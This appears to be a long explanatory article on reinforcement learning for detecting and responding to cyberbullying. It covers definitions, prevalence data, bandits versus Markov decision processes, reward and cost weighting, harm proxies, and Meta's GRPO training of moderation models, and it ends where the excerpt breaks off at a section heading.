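# Reinforcement learning against cyberbullying on social networks: design choices and risks

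## Cyberbullying, moderation and reinforcement learning

Cyberbullying is repeated, deliberate online aggression against someone in a weaker position. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns to favour those that earn more reward. Some researchers train agents to recognise bullying on social networks or to decide how the networks should respond to it.

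### What counts as cyberbullying

Research definitions of cyberbullying mostly agree on three conditions: the aggression is repeated, it is intentional, and the target is badly placed to resist. Yi and Zubiaga (2022) surveyed ten datasets and 55 detection models, and found "repeatedly", "intended" and "power imbalance" wherever a dataset's creators had defined the term carefully. Online, power can come from a large following or better technical skills, and the European Commission's *Action plan against cyberbullying* (2026) adds control over content.

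The Commission's own definition is looser in two respects. It covers behaviour whose "primary intention or effect" is to humiliate, exclude or harm someone repeatedly, so unintended harm can count. It also defines repetition by the effect on the target. A person who fears that others will keep sharing a video suffers a continuing effect, even if the uploader acted only once. Anyone who trains a program on labelled examples has to choose between these definitions, because some cases would get different labels under each.

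*Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes cyberbullying from hate speech, toxic language and offensive language, which detection research often groups with it. Hate speech attacks a group over a protected characteristic such as religion, ancestry or sexual orientation. Toxic language is rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a conversation. Offensive language insults or hurts, for instance through profanity, and often has no particular target. Researchers usually judge these three from a single message, but cyberbullying typically targets one person and only becomes apparent over a series of messages. The categories can overlap, as when someone posts antisemitic jokes under the same Jewish girl's photographs every day, which is both hate speech and bullying.

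An invented example shows why the series of messages matters. For three weeks, eleven classmates have filled every chair at their lunch table whenever Lena, who is fifteen, came near. They have also filmed her standing there with her tray and shared the clips. When Lena posts a picture of her dog, Jonas, who has far more followers at their school, comments "Saved you a seat!", as he has on everything she has posted during those weeks. The same eleven classmates like the comment, which looks like an invitation to anyone who sees it alone. Eventually Lena replies that they are all disgusting and should shut up. A filter that scores messages one at a time would allow Jonas's comments and flag Lena's reply.

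Yi and Zubiaga note that targets often use offensive words to defend themselves. They therefore propose judging whole sessions, meaning a conversation or a post together with its comments. Six of the ten datasets they surveyed keep sessions together, and only three of those also use a careful definition. Even a session would miss much of what happened to Lena, because the history spans several posts and includes events in the school canteen.

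In 2012, Dinakar, Jones and colleagues complained in *Common Sense Reasoning for Detection, Prevention, and Mitigation of Cyberbullying* that the few automatic filters then in use mostly matched lists of profane words, and that conventional statistical methods also missed subtle insults, such as those built on stereotypes. Large language models are much better than word lists at detecting sarcasm and implication, but they too can use only the context they are given.

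Bullying also changes as it goes on. Huang and colleagues divide its life cycle into four stages:

- Incubation: hostility builds without much to see, through sarcasm, exclusion or a slow gathering of attention around one person.
- Outbreak: insults, threats or humiliation come into the open.
- Diffusion: reposts, recommendation algorithms and bystanders (users who see the bullying and may join in, stay silent or help the target) carry it further.
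- Subsidence: moderation, replies that oppose the abuse, or plain loss of interest bring it down, though copies may go on circulating and the target may go on suffering.

They offer this as an abstract framework and do not expect every case to follow the sequence. It is still useful for thinking about moderation because the value of an action depends on the stage. Deleting the canteen clip on the first evening may end the matter, but deleting it after forty people have saved it achieves much less. The stages also form a loop, in which the way one episode ends affects how likely the next one is.

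### How common it is

The most recent official figure comes from a Turkish Statistical Institute survey, which Habertürk's *TÜİK* (2026) reported on 20 November. In the survey, 10.2% of children aged 6 to 17 had experienced cyberbullying. Of those, 73.3% said friends or peers were responsible, and 80.3% had received hurtful messages. So the people involved often know each other offline, and much of the context that gives a message its meaning never reaches the platform.

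Other surveys found higher rates. In the United States, the Cyberbullying Research Center's 2025 study found that more than 30% of teenagers had been cyberbullied in the previous 30 days and more than 58% of 13- to 17-year-olds at some point, according to ASIS's *Fast Facts*. The European Commission puts the share at about one in six for Europeans aged 11 to 15, apparently based on data from around 2022. Of the 6,343 young people aged 12 to 17 it also consulted, one in four had experienced cyberbullying and more than one in three had witnessed it, though young people with such experiences may have been more likely to take part.

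Much of the gap between 10% and 58% probably comes from who was surveyed and what they were asked. The Turkish survey includes six-year-olds, and a question that asks whether something has "ever" happened covers a whole childhood. The upward trend is clearer than the exact rate. Euronews (2025) reports that an OECD study found increases in all 29 European countries and regions it covered.

Figures on hateful content do not measure cyberbullying. EU Kids Online (2026), a survey of 28,465 children aged 10 to 16 in 19 countries, found that three in ten come across hateful messages at least monthly. But a hateful post about a religious minority can reach thousands of children without anyone bullying them.

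### How a platform handles a case

A moderation case usually begins when a user reports a post or account, or a program flags one. A model then scores the post, say from 0 to 1, on how likely it is to break the platform's rules. If the score passes a threshold, the system acts. Many systems send posts with middling scores to human moderators and leave those with lower scores alone. A user who loses a post or account can appeal, and a second review upholds or reverses the decision.

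Platforms automate moderation because of the volume of reports. In 2012, Dinakar and colleagues described how daily reports quickly overwhelmed small teams of complaint handlers. In the European Union, according to the European Commission, the Digital Services Act now requires platforms to offer an easy way to report illegal content, decide promptly on reports, and give priority to those from "trusted flaggers", which are recognised expert bodies. Whether a case of cyberbullying is illegal depends partly on national law.

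The possible actions range from doing nothing to permanently banning an account. A platform can ask the sender to reconsider before posting, or offer the target a way to mute the sender. It can show a comment to fewer people, hide it or delete it. It can also warn the account holder, switch off commenting or messaging for a while, or suspend the account for some days. The milder steps punish nobody, which matters when the system may have misread the situation.

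Precision and recall measure how well a system flags bullying. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are bullying, and recall is the share of bullying cases that the system flags. If a network has 100,000 comment threads, of which 1,000 contain bullying, and a model flags 90% of the bullying threads and 2% of the others, it makes 900 correct flags and 1,980 wrong ones. Recall is 90%, but precision is 900 out of 2,880, or about 31%.

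The same model would have a precision of about 95% on 100,000 threads with the mix of the Instagram dataset in Yi and Zubiaga's survey, where 29% of the sessions are bullying. Across the survey's ten datasets, the share of bullying ranges from 8% to 32%, partly because researchers look for it on platforms where it is frequent. A precision figure from such a dataset is therefore of little use for estimating precision on a live network unless one also knows how rare bullying is there.

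Raising the threshold generally improves precision but lowers recall. It does not determine which of the many possible actions a flagged case calls for.

### One decision as a reinforcement learning problem

Suppose Lena reports Jonas's comment. The agent is the program that decides what to do next. Its state is the information available to it at that moment: the comment, Jonas's earlier comments under her posts, the number of reports, both follower counts, and any previous warnings, but nothing about the lunch table. To keep the example simple, suppose the agent has four possible actions: do nothing, hide the comment, warn Jonas, or suspend him for a week.

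The agent's policy is its learned rule for choosing among the available actions. In the usual notation, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a$ in state $s$. Some time after acting, the agent receives a reward, a number that the designers decide how to calculate. The reward might go up when hostile comments to Lena stop and go down when the system punishes someone who broke no rule.

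The horizon settles how far ahead consequences count. One common way to set it is a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards, so that the agent's training aims at a large value of

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With one step a day and $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward a week from now counts for a little under half as much as one today. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts.

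At the start there is no record of whether warnings calm users like Jonas or provoke them. The agent can only find out through exploration, which means sometimes taking an action that does not look best in order to learn its effect. While exploration in a board game leads to a few lost games, on a social network it means that some targets of bullying get a response the agent estimated to be worse.

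The same vocabulary can describe the users. The survey *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026) describes a model in which each simulated user observes its neighbours' messages, its own history and the topic, then chooses to ignore, reshare, reply, click or compose. Although the model represents users rather than a moderator, a moderating agent could be trained with simulated users of this kind.

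### When an action changes what comes next

The contextual bandit is the simplest version of reinforcement learning that fits moderation. The agent sees a state, picks an action, receives a reward, and treats the next case as independent of the last. It only needs a good estimate of the reward for each action in each state.

A Markov decision process adds the chance $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The worth of an action then includes what the agent can still achieve afterwards:

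$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The value of an action is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states.

A made-up example illustrates the difference. Suppose each day's reward is minus the number of hostile messages Lena receives. If the platform suspends Jonas, she gets none on the first day, but his friends then take his side and send her four on each of the next two days. If it warns him, she gets two, then one, then none. A bandit that counts only the first day suspends him, because 0 is higher than −2. Over three days with $\gamma = 0.9$, the total discounted reward is −6.84 for the suspension and −2.9 for the warning, so the warning is better. With a more determined bully, suspension could easily be the better choice.

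If the bandit counted all three days as the outcome of its single decision, it would also choose the warning in this example. But it would still leave out the next decision. A warning puts Jonas in a new state, "already warned", in which a suspension may be easier to justify and may work better. Only the Markov decision process includes this possible benefit in the value of the warning.

The agent has to learn how states follow one another, which takes long records of the same people, and the mathematics assumes that the state contains everything that matters for the future. With bullying it rarely does, because some of the bullying happens at school or, as the European Commission points out, in channels that are not public. A bandit needs less data and is a sensible choice when cases are separate, as with a flood of throwaway spam accounts, but it is a poor fit for bullying because repetition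 is part of the definition.

### What learning adds to a threshold

The obvious advantage of reinforcement learning is in choosing among many possible actions. A platform can do some of this with score thresholds, for example by issuing a warning at 0.6, deleting the post at 0.8 and suspending the account at 0.95. But the score measures the model's confidence that someone broke a rule, so the heaviest penalty goes to the clearest violation, which may be trivial, while a threat that is only probable gets a mild one. An agent that learns the consequences of each action can account for certainty and severity separately. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025), which describes a system for choosing responses on Instagram and Facebook, goes further and calls the selection of enforcement actions, rather than yes-or-no classification, the true goal of fighting abuse. Its evidence comes from scraping,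 the automated copying of user data, not from bullying.

Reinforcement learning can also account for delayed effects, as with Jonas's friends. An agent that keeps learning can adapt when bullies change their wording and tools, while a threshold stays fixed. But the agent must also keep exploring, and a policy that engineers train once and then freeze becomes outdated like any other rule. Unlike a learned policy, a threshold can be stated in one line, and a moderator can check whether the system followed it.

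Researchers have used reinforcement learning for four tasks in this area. The first is recognising bullying, where the action is a label and the reward depends on whether the label is right. Ordinary supervised learning, which fits a model directly to labelled examples, already does this, so researchers have to show that reinforcement learning does it better. The second is choosing a response, as in the decision about Jonas. The third is choosing which bystanders the platform will ask to step in. The fourth is steering a whole platform, for example by adjusting how widely hostile posts spread. Almost every action in this fourth task changes the later states, and researchers can't rerun the same month with different settings, so they use simulated networks.

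## Defining the decision and the reward

Before training, the designers decide what the agent judges, which actions it can take, what it may observe and how far ahead it looks. They also write the reward, which sets how harm to a bullied user is weighed against harm to a wrongly punished one. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, argue that the risks specific to reinforcement learning come from these initial choices, so checking the finished system's behavior is not enough.

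### What the agent judges

The simplest unit to judge is a single post. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), a language model reads one piece of content and the platform's rules, then estimates the probability that the content breaks them. The example prompt also gives the author's name, bio, stated country, follower count and recent posts, but nothing about the person the post attacks. A post's meaning can also be unclear without the rest of the discussion. In an example from *CST* (2026), which deals with sorting web discussions by risk, the reply "I agree." may endorse a remark that excludes someone or support the person who objected to that remark.

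A better unit for bullying is the pair of author and target. In *Aggressive, Repetitive, Intentional, Visible, and Imbalanced*, Ziems, Vigfusson and Morstatter (2020) had three annotators label each of several thousand mostly aggressive tweets with the whole thread in view. The researchers then measured how many messages the two users in each pair had sent each other, how much their followers overlapped and how similar their past tweets were. Users who sent harmful messages tended to write to the target often and get few messages back. Aggressive messages were less often harmful when the two users' past tweets were similar, which is consistent with friends insulting each other for fun.

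Models that saw only the text found at most 18% of the repeated aggression in this dataset, while a model with features of the pair of users, their accounts and the thread found 64%. However, about five in six of the second model's flags were wrong, and the annotators agreed poorly on what counted as repetition. The relationship between two users therefore contains information that the wording lacks, but this model is far from usable as a detector.

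The account is a natural unit for decisions about spam or scraping. *Predictive Response Optimization* can use accounts, pieces of content or IP addresses as its units. It estimates how an action affects the unit it targets but ignores the effect on all the others, because modelling every interaction would be impractical. This simplification is tolerable for scraping. In bullying, however, nearly all the harm falls on people other than the owner of the account that the platform acts on, so an agent built this way would ignore most of the harm it is meant to reduce.

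Judging each pair of users separately can also miss repetition. If eleven classmates each write one nasty comment to Lena, no pair shows any. Ziems and colleagues therefore count aggression as repeated once the target has received two aggressive messages, whoever sent them. Applying that rule means judging the whole conversation or, better still, all the hostile contact one person has received over some weeks. But labelling a conversation doesn't determine which users to act on. As *Improving Cyberbully Detection with User Interaction* (2020) points out, the same user may be bully, victim and witness within one session. A workable design would judge the conversation first and then decide about each participant separately.

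Yi and Zubiaga attribute the small size of the carefully defined session datasets to the expense of labelling whole sessions. These datasets hold between 970 and about 4,800 sessions. The researchers who collected one of them from the video platform Vine included only sessions with at least 15 comments, because annotators needed that much context to judge repetition and power, but an agent that waits for 15 comments is slow to help anyone.

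### Actions and observations

The choice of unit affects which actions are possible. An agent that judges pairs can stop Jonas from commenting on Lena's posts and leave the rest of his account alone, so he loses very little if he turns out to be innocent. *Predictive Response Optimization* argues that intermediate actions like this improve the trade-off between abuse and disruption in a way that adjusting a threshold cannot. Its list of possible responses also includes collecting more evidence. That may be the best choice for an ambiguous first comment, although Lena then has to wait for a second one before the agent acts.

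A longer list of actions requires more exploration. If two actions work almost equally well, the agent needs many cases to tell them apart.

What the agent may observe limits what it can learn. If the state leaves out earlier warnings, the agent will treat a fifth offence like a first. Besides the items in the example of Lena's report, the state should contain the messages in both directions and the other people who joined in. Gilbert and colleagues call narrowing this information "pruning", and give the example of a driving system that observes only the road and ignores pedestrians, which makes it far easier to train. Ignoring the target's side of the exchange would be a similar shortcut for a moderation agent.

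There are also good reasons to leave some data out of the state. Scanning teenagers' private messages would uncover some bullying that public comments don't show, but it would also expose the conversations of everyone who isn't bullying anyone. The agent will not learn to avoid this loss of privacy unless the designers include it in the reward. They could instead keep private messages out of the state altogether, which is simpler and easier to verify.

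### How far ahead the agent looks

The weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ on present and future rewards add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. With one step a day, a discount factor of 0.9 gives an effective horizon of about ten days, and 0.99 gives about a hundred. Gilbert and colleagues use a self-driving car to illustrate the dangers of a badly chosen horizon. If the horizon is too short, the car may learn to slam on the brakes just before a stop sign, and if it is too long, the car may crawl along to prepare for congestion miles ahead. The bandit that suspended Jonas because it counted only the first day had too short a horizon. Over a whole school year, the outcome also depends on holidays, new friendships and changes of class, so it takes a great many cases to detect the effect of one October warning.

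A system can use a fairly long horizon without sequential planning. *Predictive Response Optimization* is a contextual bandit, but it counts everything that happens during a fixed period after each action. Its state also includes past actions, so it can respond more severely to a second offence. Its designers leave planning later decisions to future work and suggest Q-learning, a method that learns the values $Q(s,a)$ from experience.

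The main argument for a bandit is still that it needs less data. Four actions and one decision a week give 65,536 possible sequences over eight weeks, though a planning agent need not try them all. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) describes a health project whose designers chose a bandit because data on people's tooth-brushing were so noisy. They then subtracted a penalty from its reward, so that maximising the adjusted reward should better serve the long-term goal. A platform could similarly subtract a fixed penalty for each suspension to account for the retaliation that tends to come after the measured period ends, provided it has some evidence of how much retaliation to expect.

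In *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation*, Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues (2026) found that looking some way ahead substantially changed the choice of actions on a simulated platform, but looking further ahead changed little. Their simulation assumes that an action's effects on users are permanent and leaves out social interaction, so it is weak evidence about groups of teenagers. For bullying, a reasonable starting point is a bandit that takes the history as input and whose reward counts several weeks of consequences. Sequential planning becomes worthwhile once the platform has long enough records of the same people.

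### Weighing harm against wrongful punishment

The reward can now take a general form:

$$r(s,a) = -\big[\,H(s,a) + w\,C(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $H$ is the expected harm to targets after action $a$ in state $s$, $C$ is the expected burden on users who broke no rule, and $w$ is the weight on $C$. $H$ and $C$ may each be a weighted sum of several measures. *Predictive Response Optimization* uses spam to explain $w$ as the number of spam posts one would let through to avoid blocking one legitimate post.

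Suppose a platform can respond to a reported account by doing nothing, warning the user, restricting the account (no comments for a week, say) or suspending it. The losses below are invented. The last two columns give the lowest probability of bullying at which each action is best, first with $w = 1$ and then with the weight on innocent users halved.

| Action | Loss if the account is bullying | Loss if it is innocent | Best from, $w = 1$ | Best from, $w = 0.5$ |
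|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warning | 8 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Restriction | 5 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Suspension | 1 | 20 | 0.81 | 0.68 |

Let $p$ be the probability that the account is bullying. With $w = 1$, doing nothing has an expected loss of $10p$, and a warning has $8p + 0.5(1-p)$. The two are equal at $p = 0.5/2.5 = 0.20$. In general, a step from a milder action to a harsher one prevents some harm $\Delta H$ if the account is bullying and adds some cost $\Delta C$ if it is innocent, so the step pays off when

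$$p > \frac{w\,\Delta C}{\Delta H + w\,\Delta C}$$

From warning to restriction, $\Delta H = 3$ and $\Delta C = 2.5$, which gives $2.5/5.5 = 0.45$. From restriction to suspension, $\Delta H = 4$ and $\Delta C = 17$, which gives $17/21 = 0.81$. Halving $w$ halves every $\Delta C$, and the three probabilities fall to 0.11, 0.29 and 0.68.

An account with a 0.7 probability of bullying therefore goes from a restriction to a suspension, even though there is no new evidence about it. If the probabilities are accurate, 30 of every 100 such accounts belong to innocent people.

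The formula also treats severity separately from certainty. If a threat does three times the harm, every number in the first column of losses triples, and with $w = 1$ suspension becomes the best action once the probability reaches 0.59 instead of 0.81.

### A budget for wrongful actions

Few people could say offhand whether $w$ should be 1 or 0.5. It may be easier to agree on how much wrongful punishment is acceptable in total and then ask for the least harm within that budget:

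$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[H] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le B$$

The link to the weighted version is the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a price on every unit by which the cost exceeds the budget $B$. *A Markov Decision Process Analysis of the Cold Start Problem* (2014) uses such a price in a system that may forward only a limited number of items to its user. With the multiplier, the problem becomes to minimise

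$$\mathbb{E}[H] + \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C] - B)$$

For any fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda B$ does not depend on what the agent does, so the agent behaves as it would under a weighted sum with $w = \lambda$. The remaining task is to find the value of $\lambda$ at which the agent keeps to the budget.

Suppose 100 accounts each have a 0.7 probability of being abusive. Restricting them all leaves 350 units of harm to targets and places 90 units of burden on innocent users. Suspending them all leaves 70 units of harm and places 600 units of burden. Suspension therefore prevents 280 more units of harm but adds 510 units of burden, so the agent suspends the accounts if the weight on burden is below 280/510, or about 0.55, and restricts them if it is above. If burden is limited to 300 units, a weight of 0.5 exceeds the limit and a weight of 1 uses only 90 units of it. The best policy within the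 limit suspends 41 accounts and restricts 59. Raising the limit by one unit would then prevent about 0.55 units of harm.

Nothing distinguishes the accounts, so the agent would have to choose the 41 at random. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that constrained problems may in general need random policies, while ordinary Markov decision processes do not. In moderation, random suspensions would be hard to defend to the people suspended. Real accounts have different probabilities, so the platform can mostly avoid choosing at random by suspending the most certain cases first.

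An algorithm can find the price by trial:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C - B)\big)$$

After each round, the algorithm compares the measured cost $C$ with the budget. If $C$ is over budget, the penalty weight rises by an amount that depends on the step size $\eta$. If $C$ is under budget, the weight falls. Meta's system adjusts its weights daily with a related method.

Roy and colleagues show why guessing the weights by hand is a poor alternative. In a small game world, their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time and staying off forbidden ground 99% of the time. They tried seven values for each of the two penalty weights, and only 2 of the 49 combinations met both conditions while the agent still did its main task well. When they added a third condition, not running out of energy, none of the 343 combinations worked. A game is far from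 a social network, but a platform has more than three conditions to meet. Their method also lets designers state each limit as how often an event may happen, such as "at most 1% of decisions suspend an innocent user", which a non-engineer can discuss.

A penalty multiplier doesn't always enforce the limit it replaces. *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (2025) studies a filter with a hard freedom-of-speech limit and shows that finding the best filter is computationally intractable in general, even for simple linear filters. The paper therefore replaces the limit with a penalty, weighted by a multiplier. If the multiplier is too small, the filter may violate the limit, and if it is very large, the filter meets the limit but can lose much of its benefit, so the method searches for a value in between.

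### Measuring harm to the target

So far $H$ has been a given number. A platform can't observe harm directly, so it has to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. The delays in this comparison are rough estimates.

| Proxy | Delay | Main gaps | Whose interest it reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| User reports | Hours to days | Silent targets, mistaken or malicious reports | Whoever reports, including bullies |
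| Classifier scores | Seconds | Bullying that depends on history or events offline | Those who wrote the platform rules and labelled the examples |
| Repeat contact | Days to weeks | Second accounts, friends who take over, other apps | Mainly the target's |
| Targets leaving | Weeks to months | Targets who suffer but stay, people who leave for other reasons | Partly the target's, partly the platform's revenue |
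| Surveys of targets | Weeks | Few answers, none from those who have left | The target's |

Classifier scores are available immediately, but if the same model advises the agent and calculates its reward, the model's mistakes count as successes. Human labelling also has limits. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* estimates the prevalence of bullying, but counts only cases that reviewers can recognise without a deeper understanding of context, which would presumably exclude "Saved you a seat!" The estimate also depends on the reviewers. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* attributes a rise in several categories, including bullying on Facebook, largely to better reviewer training and workflows. An agent rewarded for lowering this estimate would have lost reward because the measurement improved. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* later announced that AI tools will help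 measure prevalence, which makes the estimate more like a classifier score.

Platforms also tend to count views. According to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), one published system ranks posts for human review by predicted views, predicted severity and the time a review takes. Counting views makes sense for content that harms whoever sees it, but a bullying clip watched by only forty people from the victim's school would rank low, even though the victim meets those people every day.

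Repeat contact fits the definition of bullying best, but it also drops to zero if the target leaves, so it needs to be combined with a measure of leaving. Some evidence suggests that moderation affects targets' activity. Marginal Revolution's *The economics of Twitter moderation* (2022) quotes an experiment by Rafael Jiménez Durán in which reporting hateful posts increased the activity of the people attacked but had no effect on the posters' activity. A reward based only on the posters' later behaviour would not have captured this benefit.

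Surveys come closest to measuring what the reward should capture, but answers are rare. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) explains that an agent acts more or less at random until it receives a reward signal to learn from. *Predictive Response Optimization* reports a similar problem with bug reports, which fewer than three users in a thousand filed. On Instagram, its model predicted them less accurately than always predicting zero would have, with an error of 1.13 compared with 1. The most practical approach is probably to train on repeat contact, survey a random sample of targets every few months, and change the weights when the two disagree. Some measures should stay out of the reward so that they remain useful as a check on it.

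### Why engagement is a doubtful measure of cost

Engagement is the obvious proxy for harm to innocent users, on the assumption that people use the platform less when the system annoys them. *Predictive Response Optimization* measures this harm mainly by the number of days on which an account is active. This measure misses the harm to a user who is wrongly locked out for an hour and returns the same evening, and it counts a bully's decision to quit as harm.

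Hostile content itself also produces engagement. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues tested this in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) with a browser extension that hid toxic posts from randomly chosen participants for six weeks. They asked 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube to install it, according to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). The study reports that participants with the toxic posts hidden saw fewer advertisements and spent less time on the platforms, and that their own posts became less toxic. An agent with engagement in its cost term would have been penalized for the lost engagement, even though the extension deleted no posts and suspended nobody.

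Kalra (2025) found the same conflict on a much larger scale. In an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian video platform, replacing the personalised feed with a random one lowered exposure to hateful content by 27% and overall usage by 35%. Because usage fell more than exposure, users probably saw less hate largely because they saw less content overall. Both experiments concern toxic or hateful content in general. Bullying within a school class has a smaller audience, but the likes and replies in a pile-on also count as engagement.

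Research designs can have the same problem. Tessa and colleagues set the desired levels of activity and engagement in their simulation to the averages without moderation. The simulated moderator is therefore penalized when total engagement drops, even if the lost engagement had gone to harmful posts.

The platform can measure $C$ better by drawing a random sample of its actions, having reviewers read the whole thread for each one, and counting the days of access lost by users who broke no rule. This is slower and more expensive than counting active days, but it measures the quantity in the formula.

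### Who sets the weights, and what should stay off the scale

Gilbert and colleagues write that specifying a reward often amounts to "a decision of public policy", but in practice companies make that decision. In January 2025 Meta announced steps to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes, which here means a higher $w$. By the summer it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Measured bullying and harassment on Facebook rose in the first quarter from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* attributes the rise to a spike in March. Since the measure leaves out bullying that needs context to recognize, outsiders can't tell from these figures how much the change harmed targets.

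A platform shouldn't set the weights alone, because it loses advertising revenue when a wrongly suspended user leaves but loses no money when a target suffers and stays. Targets and wrongly suspended users would choose very different values of $w$, and engineers have no special authority to decide between them. Engineers can, however, express the weights as a ratio of bullies to innocent people suspended. At the threshold of 0.81, the least certain suspensions hit about four bullies for every innocent person, and at 0.68 about two. Regulators, youth organisations and users can debate that ratio without knowing any reinforcement learning.

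Gilbert and colleagues propose that designers publish a "Reward Report" recording the measures they considered, their reasons for the reward they chose and the conditions for revising it. Publishing exact thresholds could help bullies stay just below them, which is a reason to give those numbers only to auditors, but the rest of the report can still be public.

Some harms arguably shouldn't be traded off against benefits. In a weighted sum, enough prevented harm can justify any number of wrongful suspensions. Even the penalty that Tessa and colleagues place on disproportionate actions can be outweighed by large enough gains elsewhere. A budget is stricter, but it only limits the total. *Predictive Response Optimization* describes a group of "power users", harmless people whose heavy use looks automated, and notes that the group is too small for excessive enforcement against it to affect the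 overall figures. An agent could stay within its budget while treating such a group terribly. Separate budgets for groups would help where the platform can identify them.

The strongest way to limit the agent is to remove an action from its options. If it can't permanently ban anyone until a person has read the thread, no reward can make it skip that review. Anyone can check whether this rule was followed without estimating harm or innocence.

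Limits on outcomes are harder to apply. They depend on knowing who was innocent and on which denominator is used. Meta reported that in the third quarter of 2025 about 10% of its removals were errors, and that these errors amounted to less than 0.1% of all content. A 1% cap would be exceeded if errors were measured against removals, but met if they were measured against all content. A monthly budget can also run out before the month ends, leaving people who are bullied after that with less help.

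For that reason, targets need a limit of their own, such as a rule that no credible threat may wait longer than a day. *Predictive Response Optimization* can always meet its budgets, because it measures every cost relative to doing nothing, and doing nothing is always allowed. With a guarantee for targets, doing nothing is no longer always allowed, so in a bad week there may be no policy that meets both the budgets and the guarantee. The designers have to decide beforehand which takes priority.

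## Training a model to recognise bullying

The recogniser is the model that estimates $p$, the probability that an account is bullying someone. The choice of response depends on $p$. In Lena's case, the recogniser would need Jonas's comments in order, their dates, the accounts that liked each one, and some record of how he and Lena had interacted before.

### Scoring conversations instead of posts

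Most detectors have used much less information. Yi and Zubiaga counted the inputs that published detectors use and found 23 papers that rely on profanity, two that use the number of followers, and one that uses the user's network of contacts. Early detectors also treated each message separately. According to *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026), this works well for toxic language but often misses bullying.

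A model that scores a conversation has to combine many messages into one judgement. The simplest way is to mark each comment as aggressive or harmless and check whether the aggressive ones repeat. This fails with Jonas, because none of his comments is aggressive on its own. Yi and Zubiaga also describe hierarchical attention networks, which learn how much weight to give each word within a comment and each comment within the conversation. Some versions also use the time between comments, which helps to tell a ten-minute quarrel from three weeks of mockery. None of the six conversation models compared in the survey did best on both the Instagram and the Vine data.

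Graph models add relationships by treating users as points and their replies, mentions and reposts as lines between them. Huang and colleagues think that models combining this graph with the text are better suited to detecting pile-ons in which every message looks normal but the pattern of contact does not. If the graph also includes likes, the same eleven accounts liking each of Jonas's comments would form such a pattern.

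What a model learns also depends on what the annotators counted as bullying. The guidelines for one of Yi and Zubiaga's carefully defined datasets, collected from MySpace, include "flaming", a short quarrel with no clear bully and little difference in power. A model trained on those labels will learn to flag arguments between equals and may well flag Lena's reply too.

Large language models can process a long stretch of conversation at once. In *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging*, Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues (2025) tested this on Instagram messages donated by 26 adolescents. They prompted a model, without training it, to judge each message using the 50 before it as context. A second pass rechecked every message flagged as harassment. Of 7,525 messages, 40 were harassment. The system found 24 of these and raised 109 false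 alarms, so fewer than one flag in five was right. A standard toxicity classifier found 13 and raised 135 false alarms, and it did even worse when given whole conversations.

The researchers refined their instructions on the same messages they used to evaluate the system, so it would probably do worse on new ones. Many of the cases it missed were indirect, such as a remark that all of someone's pictures are ugly.

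The labels were not very reliable. Two annotators agreed on 97.2% of messages, but since nearly all messages are harmless, they would have agreed on about 96.8% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.112, where 1 is perfect agreement. A third person settled the disagreements. This uncertainty about which label is right carries over to any training that rewards a model for matching the labels.

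### How Meta trains a language model to moderate

Rui Liu and colleagues at Meta describe in detail how to train a moderation model with reinforcement learning in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, published in December 2025. They used three tasks from Meta's platforms, which they call only Task1, Task2 and Task3. Their examples include comparing two profile images and checking a post for web links, so the tasks sound more like detecting fake accounts or spam than bullying. The results are evidence about a training method, but nobody has shown that they hold for bullying.

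The method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same case, each containing some reasoning and a verdict.
2. A scoring program gives answer $i$ a reward $R_i$. In the simplest version, this is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one.
3. The program compares each reward with the group's average to get the answer's advantage, $A_i$.
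4. An update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

The advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s + \epsilon}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the group's average reward, $s$ is the rewards' standard deviation (how widely they spread around that average), and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the model writes eight answers about a thread that experts have labelled as bullying, and six answers agree with the label. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If only two answers are right, each has an advantage of about 1.73, so a rare success has a large effect. If all eight answers agree, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the case even if all eight are wrong.

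The group average saves computation by replacing a second network that older methods train to predict the expected reward. Two further terms normally keep the model from changing too quickly. Clipping removes the incentive to change an answer's probability by more than a set fraction in a single update, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting away from its starting point. Liu and colleagues switched off the penalty because they got better results without it.

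### Shrinking explanations

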